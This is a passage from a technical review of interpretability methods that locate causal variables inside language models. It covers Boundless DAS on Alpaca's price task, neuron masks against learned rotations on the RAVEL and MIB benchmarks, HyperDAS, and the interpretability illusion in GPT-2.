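In one example from the paper, the base prompt has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source prompt has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. Both answers are "no", the first because the price is too low and the second because it is too high. Under Left Boundary, the swap replaces "not above the lower bound" with "above the lower bound", so the altered run should answer "yes". Copying the whole final state from the source would give "no", and so would copying only the price, since 9.50 is also above the base's upper bound. A subspace that passes on pairs like this one has to separate the lower-bound comparison from the upper-bound comparison.

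They trained a separate rotation for each site, using seven layers (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30) and every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They also included the token just before the price as a control, since Alpaca cannot have compared the price with anything before reading it. Each swap covered one token, because rotating ten tokens together would have required a matrix with more than 1.6 billion entries, which was too large for their graphics cards.

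Each run used 20,000 pairs for training, 200 for checks during training and 1,000 for held-out testing. Three passes through the training set took about an hour and a half. For Left and Right Boundary, the two variables had to have the same width, and each swap changed only one of them. Wu and colleagues repeated every run with three random seeds and reported the one with the highest IIA. They argued that the aim is to measure the best possible alignment, and that an optimiser can get stuck before reaching it.

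### Two algorithms fit and two do not

The table gives the highest IIA at any site. The baseline is the approximate score with a random rotation in place of the learned one.

| Algorithm | Baseline | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Both boundary-check algorithms score at least as high as Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85. A swap can exceed the model's accuracy because it sometimes puts a run that would have given a wrong answer into a clearer state. The boundary-check algorithms gain 0.40 and 0.36 over their baselines, and the other two gain 0.10 and 0.12.

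Each figure is the highest over dozens of sites and three seeds, which favours lucky results. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of an IIA of 0.86 is about 0.01, so the selection might add two or three percentage points but could not produce a 14-point gap. The tutorial also gives a result with much less selection. Wu trained a single rotation for Left Boundary on 8,000 pairs at one token in layer 15, and it reached an IIA of 0.96 on 1,000 test pairs. The model's accuracy in that set-up was 0.92.

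The two successful algorithms are compatible. Left Boundary leaves the upper-bound check inside the output step, so a network that computes both checks fits both descriptions. Left and Right Boundary scores slightly lower, probably because finding two subspaces of equal width at once is harder.

The evidence against the other two is weaker than it appears from the scores. Their variables depend only on the two bounds, which come before every tested token in the prompt. Alpaca could store a midpoint at one of those earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when it reads the price. In that case, the midpoint might be hard to find at any tested site. Wu and colleagues say that a failed search does not prove the structure is missing, and that the method could also miss variables stored in a highly nonlinear way.

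IIA is high around layer 10 at token 75, one or two tokens after the price, and again in later layers at the last token of the prompt. It is much lower at the tokens in between, 76 to 79. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model completes the boundary checks near token 75 and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer. They used rotations at only every fifth layer, so the results locate these steps only roughly.

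They also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca gets wrong. The highest IIA for Left and Right Boundary was 0.71, compared with 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca gets right, and the pattern of scores across sites correlated at 0.84 with the original one. They suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. But some of the 0.71 arises because there are only two possible answers, so disturbing a wrong answer tends to make it right.

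None of these tests repeats the decomposition that changed the interpretation of the BERT result. The swapped subspace might hold "above the lower bound" as a single fact, or it might hold both the source's price and its lower bound, which a later layer then compares. The example above would give "yes" in either case.

### Do the directions work on other prompts?

A learned rotation might depend on details of the training prompts, so Wu and colleagues tested the learned directions in new settings. The correlation in the table measures how closely the pattern of IIA across sites matches that of the main experiment.

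| Setting | Task accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on bounds 5.49 and 8.49 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Same rotation, bounds 2.51 and 5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant sentence before the prompt | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

To test a new bracket, they trained a rotation for Left Boundary on one fixed pair of bounds and then used it with another. A subspace that only separated prices above 5.49 from those below would have failed, because it would count prices from 2.51 up to 5.49 as too low even though they are inside the new bracket. The result is good evidence that the subspace represents the outcome of the comparison. However, both brackets are 3.00 dollars long, so this test doesn't show whether the result holds for brackets of other lengths.

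The irrelevant sentences came from GPT-4 and included "Koalas start each day with a long nap." They changed the content of the prompt and moved the price to a later position. IIA for Left and Right Boundary fell by only about three points from 0.86, and the successful sites were almost the same relative to the price.

Changing the answer words barely moved the highest IIA but lowered scores at the last token in the top three tested layers. Without those sites, the correlation with the original pattern rises from 0.87 to 0.92. Wu and colleagues suggest that near the output, the model has already merged the boundary checks with the words it is about to produce. At those sites, the directions learned on "yes" and "no" prompts are partly directions for the answer words. Testing only with the original wording would not have revealed this, because the swap gives the right answer either way.

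All these tests use variations of one template. They show that the directions do more than fit the training pairs, but not that Alpaca compares numbers the same way in other tasks.

### How wide is the subspace?

Wu and colleagues tracked the boundary in a sample of 100 of their training runs. In some runs it shrank to zero by the end, which they took to mean that the site played no significant causal role. In the rest, each variable ended with 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096 directions. IIA in these runs levelled off early and stayed level while the boundary kept shrinking.

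Wu and colleagues sorted the runs by their final width and then reported the width of those that had not reached zero, so the 5–10% describes only successful runs. It does not measure how often a search at a promising site succeeds. A run may also have ended at zero because of something other than an uninformative site, such as an unlucky seed.

Their conclusion that a variable "only needs" 5–10% of the space also goes beyond the result. The stable IIA shows that the wider subspaces from earlier in training were unnecessary, but not that 200 directions are the minimum. In principle, a true-or-false variable needs only one direction, and one direction gave an IIA of 0.88 in the equality network. Training a new rotation at fixed widths of 1, 10 and 100 directions would show how many directions Alpaca needs.

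How far the boundary shrinks depends on the loss, and the objective printed in the paper contains only the cross-entropy. This term penalises a subspace that is too small to carry the variable, or so large that it also carries other facts from the source, such as whether its price is below the upper bound. Between these limits, the loss may not change with width, because adding a direction that later layers ignore, or one on which the two runs agree, has no effect on it. The final width could then depend on where the boundary started and how long training ran. Cross-entropy alone would also do little to shrink the boundary to zero at an uninformative site.

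In the tutorial code, Wu adds the sum of the boundaries, multiplied by 1.0, to the cross-entropy. Stanford NLP's *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, a second tutorial for the same software, adds the same term. The paper's formula does not include such a penalty, but the original experiments probably used one, since so many boundaries vanished.

With a penalty, training stops shrinking the subspace when removing another direction would raise the cross-entropy by more than it lowers the penalty. In the tutorial, the total loss, including the penalty, is 0.35 on the last training batch, so the code evidently stores the boundary as a fraction of the space rather than a count of directions. If a boundary of 1 stands for all 4,096 directions, each direction adds 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, to the penalty. The learned width is then roughly the number of directions that each lower the cross-entropy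 by more than 0.00024, a threshold the experimenter sets.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that swapping a share w of the space leaves the cross-entropy e^(−w/0.03) above its minimum, so that each extra 3% of the space divides the excess by about 2.7. With a penalty of λ × w, the total is lowest at

w = 0.03 × ln(1 / (0.03λ))

| Penalty λ | Learned width |
|---|---|
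| 0.1 | 17.4% |
| 1 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 3.6% |

The network is the same in all three rows. Without a penalty, the loss in this example would keep falling as the boundary moved outwards, so the best width would be that of the whole space.

Widths from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *Interpretability at Scale* gives 5–10% for Alpaca, while *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) gives 14.88% and 46.87% for two variables in GPT-2. The networks may spread some of these variables more widely than others, but the penalties, schedules and amounts of training may also differ.

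Ordinary DAS doesn't avoid the problem, because the experimenter still needs a rule for choosing k. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of how a model represents numbers in text and images, chose the smallest k that kept, on all four of its tasks, at least 90% of the IIA reached with 32 directions. Sixteen directions fell short on two tasks, and 22 were enough on all four. A threshold of 80% or 95% might have given a different k, but readers can see the rule and judge the result accordingly.

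### Random rotations and a random network

In one control, Wu and colleagues kept the learned boundaries but replaced the learned rotation with a random one. At layer 10 and token 75, IIA for Left and Right Boundary fell from 0.83 to 0.53, so the result depends on which directions are swapped as well as how many.

But this control is easy to beat, because a random subspace with 5–10% of the directions moves the state, on average, only 5–10% of the way to the source along any direction that affects the output. The output will usually stay at the base's answer, which is the predicted answer for about half the pairs. The control's rotation is also untrained, so the control cannot show how high an IIA an optimiser could reach by exploiting chance structure.

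A second control addresses that possibility. Wu and colleagues trained Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random, untrained parameters. This network's accuracy on the price task is near 0% because its output could be any word in the vocabulary. The learned swaps scored between 0% and 69%, depending on the token. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%.

The optimiser had found directions in a random network that made it output "yes" or "no", but none that distinguished the two cases. Wu and colleagues could also steer the network towards "dog" and "give" in the same way. A score in the 0.60s can therefore come from pushing the output towards a frequent answer. The two rejected algorithms scored not far above that, at 0.70 and 0.72, while the boundary-check algorithms scored well above it.

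The swaps found in the random network scored 0% on all the robustness checks, whereas the directions found in Alpaca kept nearly all their accuracy. This contrast is the paper's strongest evidence that Boundless DAS found structure Alpaca had learned. The swaps also scored 0% on a second random network with a different seed, but this is weaker evidence because a rotation learned on Alpaca would probably fail in another trained network too.

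The control covers only the first layer. Wu and colleagues expect chance structure to be more common in very large models, so testing on new prompts matters more as models grow.

### Later work on the same task

Grant and colleagues returned to the tutorial's version of the experiment after finding that its swaps produced unnatural states. For each pair, they generated another prompt on which the variables naturally have the values the swap is meant to create. They added a loss term that pulls the swapped state towards the state on that prompt. With a small weight on this term, the swapped states moved closer to natural ones, and IIA stayed the same or rose slightly.

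The result is encouraging for the boundary-check explanation because the swap does not depend on the most unnatural states. It also shows that more than one rotation reaches the same IIA, so the original loss did not determine a unique subspace. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller departures from natural states make a swap less likely to activate an unused pathway, but do not rule out that possibility.

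In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the price task on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They assumed the algorithm with two boundary checks, located its variables with DAS, and tested whether those variables could predict when the model would answer correctly. Their main method swaps a variable's value from a new prompt into runs on prompts the model has answered correctly. If the altered runs give the answers the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable correctly on the new prompt.

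Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On ordinary prompts, the swaps scored 0.907, and a simple classifier trained on the state at the last token scored 0.955. When the currency format changed, for example from dollars to lira, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The classifier's score fell to 0.627, while the swaps scored 0.856. The model's own confidence scored at most 0.631.

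This is a harder test than a high IIA on prompts like those used in training, because the variables have to help predict behaviour that wasn't used to find them. Across their tasks, higher IIA generally went with better prediction, but some subspaces in early layers had high IIA and were still poor at predicting errors on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

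## Neuron masks against learned rotations on the RAVEL and MIB benchmarks

The price task did not show whether a learned subspace holds only the variable it is named after. IIA can show this only if some prompts test other facts that the swap might carry over. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around such prompts. For example, it tests whether a swap can change the model's answer about a city's country without changing its answers about the continent and language.

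### Cause and Iso

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type of entity has four to six attributes. For cities, these are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone. The base prompt always asks for one attribute. The source prompt may ask for an attribute of another entity or only mention that entity.

Suppose the source is "Tokyo is a large city", and the experimenter has a candidate subspace for the country at the last token of the city's name. Two base prompts can test it:

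- One asks which country Paris is in. The model normally answers "France", and after the swap it should answer "Japan".
- The other begins "People in Paris speak". The model normally answers "French", and after the same swap it should still answer "French".

The Cause score is the share of swaps that give the targeted attribute its source value. The Iso (isolation) score is the share that leave another attribute at its base value, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score, called Disentangle, is

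Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Making no swap gives a Disentangle score of about 50%, because Iso is close to 100% and Cause is close to 0 (higher where the two entities often share a value). A score near 50% is therefore no evidence that a method has found anything.

A perfect score for a city's country would also require the swap to make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe, even though a country determines its continent. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable and regard this as a finding about how the model organises knowledge. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that attributes sharing as much information as country and continent would not naturally sit in separate subspaces. A low Iso score may therefore be due as much to how the model represents the attributes as to the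 method being tested.

### A sigmoid for each neuron

Differential binary masking (DBM) gives each coordinate i a trainable number a_i and computes its weight as

m_i = sigmoid(a_i / T)

The swap then mixes the base and source activations separately for each neuron, using the formula at the start of the report. Unlike the Hard Concrete gates in the LSTM experiments, these weights involve no random draws. They approach 0 or 1 because the temperature T falls during training, from 0.01 to 0.0000001 in RAVEL. A neuron with a_i = 0.02 has a weight of 0.88 at the starting temperature and almost exactly 1 when T reaches 0.001. After training, Huang and colleagues keep only the neurons whose weights are very close to 1.

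The loss is the cross-entropy with the source's value for the targeted attribute, plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of a_i. As printed, this penalty pulls a_i towards zero, where the weight is 0.5 instead of 0. The final threshold excludes such a coordinate, but during training the network receives an equal mixture of the two runs' values there, so the binarised swap can differ from the one that training optimised.

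DAS uses the same pairs and cross-entropy but is much more flexible. In Llama2-7B, the model Huang and colleagues studied, a neuron mask has 4,096 adjustable numbers, while a 128-dimensional DAS subspace has 524,288.

Neither loss includes any prompts about the other attributes. Huang and colleagues therefore added an isolation loss to make multi-task versions of both methods, MDBM and MDAS. For a target attribute A with n other attributes, the loss is

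L = L_Cause(A) + (1/n) × Σ L_Iso(A*)

where the sum runs over every other attribute A*. L_Iso(A*) is the cross-entropy between the output after the swap and the base's own value of A*. It has the same role as the operation-invariance triples in the variable-binding experiments.

### Rotations do better, and isolation makes the difference

Huang and colleagues swapped the residual stream at the entity's last token and reported results for the best layer. They ran separate tests on entities absent from training and on entities seen in training but placed in new prompts. The table gives Disentangle scores averaged over the five entity types, then the score's two components for unseen cities.

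| Method | Unseen entities | New prompts | Cause, unseen cities | Iso, unseen cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full swap | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

Principal components are closely related to the singular vectors in the belief-tracking experiments. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For both methods, Huang and colleagues chose which features to swap using a linear classifier that predicts the attribute, rather than the results of swaps.

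The neuron masks are barely better than doing nothing. Rotations score higher on held-out data, so their advantage does not come only from memorising the training pairs. The earlier two-neuron example shows one way a rotation can gain this advantage.

On unseen cities, MDAS leads DAS only because its Iso is 38.5 points higher; its Cause is 15.9 points lower. The average also hides failures such as the one on unseen verbs, where MDAS has an Iso of 90.2% but a Cause of only 8.8%, for a Disentangle score of 49.5%. Swapping its subspace rarely changes the targeted attribute of a new verb, and DAS scores slightly higher, at 51.8%.

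The neuron-mask method, DBM, has similar cases. It scores 2.0% on Cause and 98.0% on Iso for the size of unseen physical objects, and 0.3% and 98.6% for the birth years of unseen laureates. Huang and colleagues chose each method's settings by the Disentangle score on a tuning set, which can favour a nearly empty mask when every wider mask lowers Iso more than it raises Cause.

Some attributes were hard to separate with every supervised method. Country and language tended to change together, as did latitude and longitude. With DAS, intervening on any city attribute also changed the continent and the timezone. This is partly due to the wording of the answers, since most timezone names, such as "Asia/Shanghai", start with a continent. Language and continent were easier to separate. With MDAS, separation also improved in deeper layers. For country, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at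 layer 16.

### Why a mask trained on Cause alone grows

Huang and colleagues varied the number of swapped dimensions from about 1% to about 50% of those available. Swapping more dimensions generally raised Cause scores and lowered Iso scores.

Training on Cause alone favours wide masks, because including any coordinate that moves the output even slightly towards the source's answer lowers the loss. The loss doesn't change if that coordinate also encodes the language, since no training prompt tests for it, so only the penalty limits the mask's width.

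Suppose, for example, that the mask already swaps enough neurons for the model to score the source's country 2 higher than the base's country. If these are the only two possible answers, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127. Swapping one more neuron raises the difference in scores to 2.1 and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.116. Training on Cause alone keeps this neuron if the penalty for adding it is below 0.011.

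Now suppose the same neuron also affects the language. On a prompt about the language, the extra swap turns the base answer's lead of 2 into a deficit of 1. The isolation loss rises from 0.127 to 1.313, far more than the Cause loss falls, so a multi-task mask drops the neuron even without a penalty. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that DBM worked best with a penalty strength of about 0.001, while MDBM generally worked best with none.

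The width of a mask trained on Cause alone is weak evidence of how widely the model spreads the information. The width depends on the penalty, as in Boundless DAS, and the mask may include neurons that mainly carry other information.

An isolation loss makes the mask's width more meaningful, but only for the attributes it tests. A neuron that encodes a city's population could still enter the mask without penalty, because RAVEL has no prompts about population.

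For rotations, width is an even weaker guide to how many directions matter, because a wide subspace can include directions that make little difference, as in the price task. For most attributes, DAS and MDAS scored highest with larger subspaces, such as 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 directions, although MDAS also did well with only about 4% of them.

### Five tasks in MIB

The circuit track of MIB compared ways of finding connections. In its second track, for causal variables, Mueller and colleagues compare ways of finding a named quantity inside a vector. It has five tasks:

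- simple multiple-choice questions whose answer is stated in the prompt
- grade-school science questions in the same format (the easy part of the ARC dataset)
- RAVEL's questions about the continent, country and language of cities
- two-digit addition
- indirect object identification

Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B cover the first four tasks, Qwen2.5-0.5B does only the simple multiple-choice questions, and GPT-2 Small does indirect object identification.

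For the multiple-choice tasks, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right option and then retrieves the letter beside it. Prompt pairs in which both the position and the letter differ can distinguish these two steps. If the right option is fourth in the source prompt, swapping the position should produce the letter of the base prompt's fourth option, while swapping the letter should produce the letter of the source's right option.

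Mueller and colleagues trained the same kind of mask over neurons, principal components and the features of public sparse autoencoders. They lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.01 and did not penalize mask size. For DAS, they fixed the subspace size in advance at 16 directions for the position, half of the space for the letter and an eighth for the city attributes.

The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

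| Variable | DAS | Neuron mask | Principal-component mask | Autoencoder mask | Full swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter, simple questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Letter, science questions | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
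| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest average in every row. The best-layer score is less informative for the letter, because swapping the last token's entire final state must reproduce the source's answer, so a method can score 100 there without separating the letter from anything else.

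The city scores have a different baseline. Half of the base prompts ask about the targeted attribute and half about another, so an intervention that changed nothing would score roughly 50%. The neuron mask's average of 53% for the country attribute is therefore very weak, and the 58% from DAS is only modest.

Principal components and autoencoder features generally did no better than plain neurons. This is disappointing for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to provide more meaningful units. The swap itself limits them, because an autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activation exactly and Mueller and colleagues add the base's reconstruction error back after swapping features. Any information about the variable in that error stays at its base value, even if the mask selects every feature.

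A shortage of training data may partly explain the results for principal components. On the simple multiple-choice task, which has only about 100 training examples, the principal-component mask averaged 22% for the letter in Qwen2.5, compared with 46% for the neuron mask and 86% for DAS.

On addition, no method clearly located the carried digit. Indirect object identification uses a different measure, the squared error in predicting the model's preference between the two names. For the position of the sentence's subject, DAS and the neuron mask were almost equal, at 2.20 and 2.22. For the subject's name, DAS did better, at 2.08 against 2.35. But a squared error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical error of 1.44, nearly as large as the 1.54 change in preference that the hypothesis predicts from swapping the name. Some of this error may be ordinary variation between prompts, which the hypothesis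 does not model, but the evidence for a separate name variable is not strong.

### The shared task and newer methods

One team entered the causal-variable track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 competition. Arad and colleagues describe the two extensions of DAS that the team submitted. One passes the mixed features through a small neural network, and the simpler one passes them only through a function that squashes large values.

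On the city attributes in Llama-3.1, the simpler method averaged 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, 9 to 12 points above DAS. The version with the neural network scored almost the same. Gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions, and the simpler method did not improve on DAS for the carried digit.

Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear map can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows this on the equality task that Geiger and colleagues used for DAS. With linear maps, IIA fell in some layers. With nonlinear maps, these differences between layers disappeared, so IIA no longer gave evidence about where the variable was. The neural network in the shared task was active only during training, which should make this less of a problem at test time. The similar scores of the two methods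 also suggest that most of the gain doesn't need the more flexible map.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies the DBM mask to units from a mixture of factor analysers, a model that divides the activation space into regions and gives each region a few directions of its own. On MIB's validation data for the city attributes, these units beat principal components and autoencoder features by 3 to 16 points, and beat neurons in five of six cases. On multiple-choice questions, they beat autoencoder features by up to 15 points but did not beat the neuron mask on Gemma. The weak results for principal components and autoencoder features therefore do not extend to all features learned without labels.

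In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, removed the need for labelled pairs. The experimenter lists the possible answers for each prompt and states which of them should result from a swap. For a multiple-choice question, the list is just the four option letters in order. The method measures how the unaltered model divides its probability among the four positions on the source, then trains a subspace so that the swapped run divides it in the same way on the base. For RAVEL, the target is

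γ × (source's probabilities) + (1 − γ) × (base's probabilities)

where γ is 1 if the prompt asks about the targeted attribute and 0 otherwise. This target combines the Cause and Iso requirements in one rule. On MIB, the method performs on par with supervised alignment given the same amount of data and training. Because its targets come from the model, it can also follow a variable on questions the model gets wrong.

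Isolation remains difficult in newer models. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, applied Cause and Iso tests to categories in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For example, a swap from a run on Australia into a run on Amsterdam should make the model classify Amsterdam as a country but still place it in the Netherlands. Learned subspaces again did best, ahead of neuron masks and autoencoder features, but only partially separated the category from other facts. Adding an isolation loss helped, as did swapping subspaces in several neighbouring layers at once.

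### HyperDAS: choosing the tokens as well

With all these methods, the experimenter must choose a token or try several. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates that choice with a second network, called a hypernetwork. It takes as input a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's internal states on both prompts. It produces a subspace and a table of weights that pairs tokens in the base with tokens in the source.

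For base token b, the state that supplies the new values is

h̃_b = g_b × h_b + Σ_c G_bc × s_c

Here h_b is the token's own state, s_c is the state of source token c, and the weights g_b and G_bc lie between 0 and 1. The method then swaps only the part of h̃_b that lies in the learned subspace, which usually has 128 directions. It therefore selects tokens by degree during training but swaps the directions completely.

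At test time, Sun and colleagues make the choice discrete. They keep a pair of source and base tokens only if its weight is the highest for both tokens, and set all other weights to zero. To prepare for this, they add a sparsity loss in the second half of training, which penalizes a source token when its weights across all base tokens sum to more than 1.

In an experiment on occupations, Sun and colleagues trained three versions of the hypernetwork with different amounts of sparsity loss, and all three scored about 94% on Disentangle with soft weights. Without the sparsity loss, the hypernetwork copied from the last token of the source's entity into most of the base tokens. This worked only when one source token could supply many base tokens, so it failed under the one-to-one rule. With too much sparsity loss, the hypernetwork blended the states of all the tokens and failed entirely once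 the weights became discrete.

The second failure probably occurs because the loss, though meant to encourage clear choices, does not penalise an even mixture of many tokens. Suppose both prompts have ten tokens. Copying one source token fully into all ten base tokens gives that source token a total weight of 10, which the loss penalises. If each base token instead keeps an eleventh of its own value and takes an eleventh of each source token's value, each source token has a total weight of only 0.91, and the penalty is zero.

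The 94% score with soft weights therefore did not indicate whether the method had found particular tokens. Sun and colleagues describe the blended solution as closer to steering or editing the model than to interpreting it, because the many adjustable weights let training construct a state that produces the desired answer.

The hypernetwork could also earn a high Iso score without finding a subspace that separates one attribute from another. If the base prompt asks for Vienna's country and the description asks for the latitude, the correct result is no change, so a hypernetwork that has access to the question can score well by not swapping. Sun and colleagues found that training did produce this shortcut. They blocked it by hiding the word naming the attribute, and everything after it in the base prompt, from the hypernetwork.

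With the sparsity loss and this safeguard, HyperDAS averaged 84.7% on Disentangle in Llama3-8B, compared with 76.0% for MDAS at a fixed token, and used about 2.4 times as much training compute. On cities, the Cause score rose from 55.8% to 70.8% and the Iso score from 77.9% to 93.9%.

For city names with three tokens, the method read the source's information from the last token in at least 95% of cases but often wrote it into the base at the second-last token. When Sun and colleagues required the same rule for reading and writing, the average score fell to 76.9%, almost level with MDAS. Most of that drop came from verbs, where the score fell from 96.0% to 62.6%, while cities improved slightly. The best place to write a new value need not be where the model normally stores it, so a successful swap at a token does not show that the information was there in the base run.

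## Indirect object identification: when a learned subspace works for the wrong reason

Swapping a learned direction inside a single vector may change the answer exactly as predicted, even though the network does not use that direction on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen in indirect object identification, where the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

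Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The signal mainly encodes the name position, meaning whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to attend to the other name and copy that name to the output. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little to the task.

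### Two ineffective directions that work together

A direction passes a swap test only if the activation along it differs between the two inputs and can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of the direction. One part, called disconnected, varies with the input, but no later layer uses it. The other part is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but has the same value on both inputs. Swapping either part alone leaves the output unchanged. Swapping along their sum changes the output because it moves the dormant part by an amount that depends on the disconnected part.

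Their example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden neurons are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals x. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| What the swap replaces | State after the swap | Output |
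|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The coordinate along the last direction is the sum of the first two neurons divided by √2. It is 1/√2 on the base and 5/√2 on the source. The swap raises it by 4/√2, which adds 2 to each of these neurons, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This reproduces the effect of the third neuron without changing that neuron, even though replacing the first two neurons completely has no effect on the output.

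Optimising for large effects tends to produce such mixtures. If the direction makes an angle θ with the disconnected part, the dormant part moves by cos θ × sin θ times the difference between the inputs. This product is largest at 45 degrees, where it is one half.

### The name-position direction in GPT-2 Small

The MLP block in layer 8 has 3,072 neurons, but they affect the rest of the network only through a matrix that turns their activations into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions are therefore disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later.

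Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for name position in these neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, so a successful swap should make the model choose "John". The test sentences used a template, names, objects and places that did not appear in training.

The table shows what share of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed, on average. At 100% the model has no preference, above 100% it prefers the wrong name, and below 0% its original preference has grown. Every part of the residual stream can be read by at least one later component, so the team split that site into the part that three of the name-copying heads can read and the remainder.

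| Swap at the last token | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its part that reaches later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its part that the heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
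| Only the rest of it | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction behaves like the one in the small network. Removing its disconnected part eliminates most of its effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. Its two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture the calculation predicts.

The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect under the same tests. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name-copying heads' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the heads in layers 7 and 8 already associated with the signal write different values along the residual-stream direction for the two name orders.

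Using more directions did not solve the problem. Swapping a learned subspace of 100 MLP directions removed 62% of the preference. The team then split each direction into its disconnected part and the remainder. Swapping all 200 resulting directions covered more of the activation, but the effect fell to 17%. In the residual stream, a similar split left the effect at about 200%.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP blocks between two components that exchange a signal. The block receives the signal, so some combination of its neurons will vary with it, and its output matrix can write in any direction that later components read. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and testing a direction's role by more than its effect on the answer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* follows the advice to search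 in the residual stream. Its method also looks for nearly independent subspaces, which should help because, in the small network, the misleading direction and its perpendicular partner both depend entirely on x, and swapping only one of them breaks the link between them.

### Changing facts through the same route

The second test used facts stored in the larger GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, Makelov and colleagues learned an MLP direction meant to change the model's answer, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They swapped the activation along that direction at the last token of the subject's name.

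The learned directions often changed the answer, but removing the disconnected part eliminated the effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. Being able to change a fact at a site is therefore poor evidence that the site normally supplies that fact.

This also bears on ROME, a fact-editing method that makes a small permanent change to an MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by altering one direction in the activation. Without its disconnected part, the altered direction barely raised the probability of the new fact. This may explain an earlier finding that ROME's edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

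### The reply from the developers of DAS

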